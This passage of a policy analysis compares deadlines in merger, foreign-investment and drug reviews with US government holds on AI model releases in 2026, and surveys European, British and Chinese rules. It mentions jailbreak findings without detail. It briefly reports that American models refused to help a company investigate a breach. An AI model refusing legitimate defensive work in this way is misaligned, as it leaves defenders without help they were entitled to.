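| Review | Deadline | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Large mergers | 30 days, or 30 days after the companies supply any extra documents officials demand | The companies may merge |
| Foreign investment | 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation, sometimes 15 more, and 15 for the President | The deal may go ahead, but usually without the protection of a formal clearance |
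| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of a new drug | A target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, often after a 60-day initial check | The drug stays off the market |

In merger review, officials can often delay a deal without going to court. This weakens what looks like the best protection for a company, the rule that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission must normally persuade a judge to stop the deal. Officials often ask the companies to promise not to close until the agency has had more time, and the companies usually agree because the alternative may be an immediate lawsuit. Major investigations can last about a year. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission also began sending letters to companies whose waiting period was about to end, warning that it might challenge their deals later. An AI developer with a legal right to launch on day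 31 could receive the same kind of letter.

Companies under foreign-investment review face a similar problem when officials are not ready to approve a deal by the deadline. The companies can withdraw their application and resubmit it, which restarts the review period. Nippon Steel and US Steel did this in September 2024, which delayed the decision until after the presidential election. Withdrawing was formally voluntary, but the companies did it to avoid a likely refusal.

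The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline can also make a review worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the agency's deadline later had more serious safety problems than other drugs, and they suspected that reviewers were hurrying. The FDA disputed the analysis, but the same risk is plausible for AI models because there are few testers and several developers may submit models in the same month.

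### What safeguards would have changed in June 2026

Reformers have proposed or could borrow at least six safeguards. The table applies each to the two disputes of that month.

| Safeguard | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Anthropic could have checked whether a narrow jailbreak was enough to require withdrawal | OpenAI could have planned for a limited launch, or shown that it did not need one |
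| Deadline, then automatic right to release | No effect, unless emergency orders also expired | No effect under a 30-day limit |
| Written reasons | Anthropic would have received the details it says officials never gave | OpenAI would have had a stated concern to answer |
| Independent testers | They could have tried Amazon's technique on other models | They could have judged how close the model came to a working attack |
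| Disclosure of conditions | The public would know how much computing power Anthropic promised | The public would know what OpenAI changed |
| Ban on government shares in reviewed companies | No effect | No effect on the delay, but no basis for the talks about a 5 per cent stake |

A published standard would have helped most before the launch, but what it requires matters as much as having one. It could not sensibly require a model that nobody can jailbreak, which Reddie calls unattainable. It could instead use the narrower of Hoefer's two tests, which considers only what the model adds to abilities that are already available. Very strict filters also hinder defenders. The senators wrote that the company OpenAI's models broke into had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. Just Security suggested that Commerce start by publishing guidance on the threat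 and on what a developer must do to remove it, which needed no new law.

A deadline would have changed little in June, because officials held GPT-5.6 for only 13 days and Fable 5 was already on sale. It would do more to limit what officials could threaten. The developer in the invented example loses $20 million a day and faces a 40 per cent chance of a 90-day hold. If the law capped any hold at 30 days, the expected delay would fall from 44.4 days to 20.4 and the expected concession from $333 million to $153 million. The cap works only if officials cannot get extensions just by asking for them.

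Emergency orders need their own time limit. A federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for only 14 days, with one extension of the same length. Under a similar rule without an extension, the order against Fable 5 would have expired on June 26, four days before Lutnick withdrew it. More importantly, Commerce would have had to prepare evidence for a judge in the meantime.

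Officials could give a developer written reasons and put secret details in a classified annex. Foreign-owned companies already have a similar right. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had blocked a Chinese-owned company's wind-farm purchase, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. It would be strange for an American developer to get less. But an agency can satisfy a rule requiring written reasons with a paragraph of standard phrases unless a judge can ask for more.

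Anthropic relied largely on its own review of Fable 5, and the government pointed to a unit of the department that issued the order, so independent testers would have addressed the central disagreement. The UK AI Security Institute had been evaluating the models, but The Next Web reported that it lost access along with everyone else. A statute could let approved testers keep working during a hold, but it would also need to stop the developer from choosing and paying testers who depend on its business.

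Congress has required disclosure of bargains before. When the Justice Department settles a merger lawsuit, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires it to publish the terms, invite comments for 60 days and ask a judge whether the settlement serves the public interest. Companies must also disclose most of their lobbying contacts about the settlement. After the department settled a case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2025, critics alleged that lobbyists had bypassed its antitrust staff by appealing to their superiors, and several states used this procedure to question the deal in court. Sixty days would be far too long to hold back a model, but officials could publish the terms of a bargain over its release after the launch. Demanding a political favour would be much riskier for officials if they had to disclose it a month later.

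A ban on government shareholding would prevent a future conflict of interest. Existing criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but it does not apply to the President or cover shares that the government owns.

None of these safeguards would stop Commerce from sending an export order to a developer whose model had passed the review. Foreign-investment law addresses this problem by barring officials from reopening a cleared deal unless the companies lied or broke their promises. A model review would need a similar rule, with an exception for dangers that nobody knew about when the model was cleared.

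### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union does not require approval before a general-purpose AI model goes on sale, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

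The Commission must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act also allows a form of bargaining, since the Commission may close a case if the provider offers measures against the risk, and can make those promises binding. This resembles what Lutnick did on June 30, but the law limits the promises to reducing a systemic risk, and a promise of computing power for shared government priorities would be hard to describe that way. The procedure is too new to show how closely officials will follow it, and nothing stops them from calling a company before they start it.

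Britain relies on voluntary tests. Its AI Security Institute has respected technical staff but no power to clear or block a model, so it has little to trade. Developers cooperate because they want its expertise and good relations with the British government, so its access is fragile, as it found when the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers go first.

China's rules come closest to a licence. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators test the model before launch. They publish lists of registered services, and a national standard sets out the risks to test for and how often a model must refuse forbidden questions. Chinese developers therefore have more written criteria than American developers received in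 2026.

Some of those criteria are political, such as the requirement that services uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on content that undermines state power. A demand that would be an unlawful condition in the United States is therefore an ordinary part of the Chinese test. The measures also exempt companies that do not serve the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can offer a model to foreign users, including those who have just lost access to an American one, without waiting for registration.
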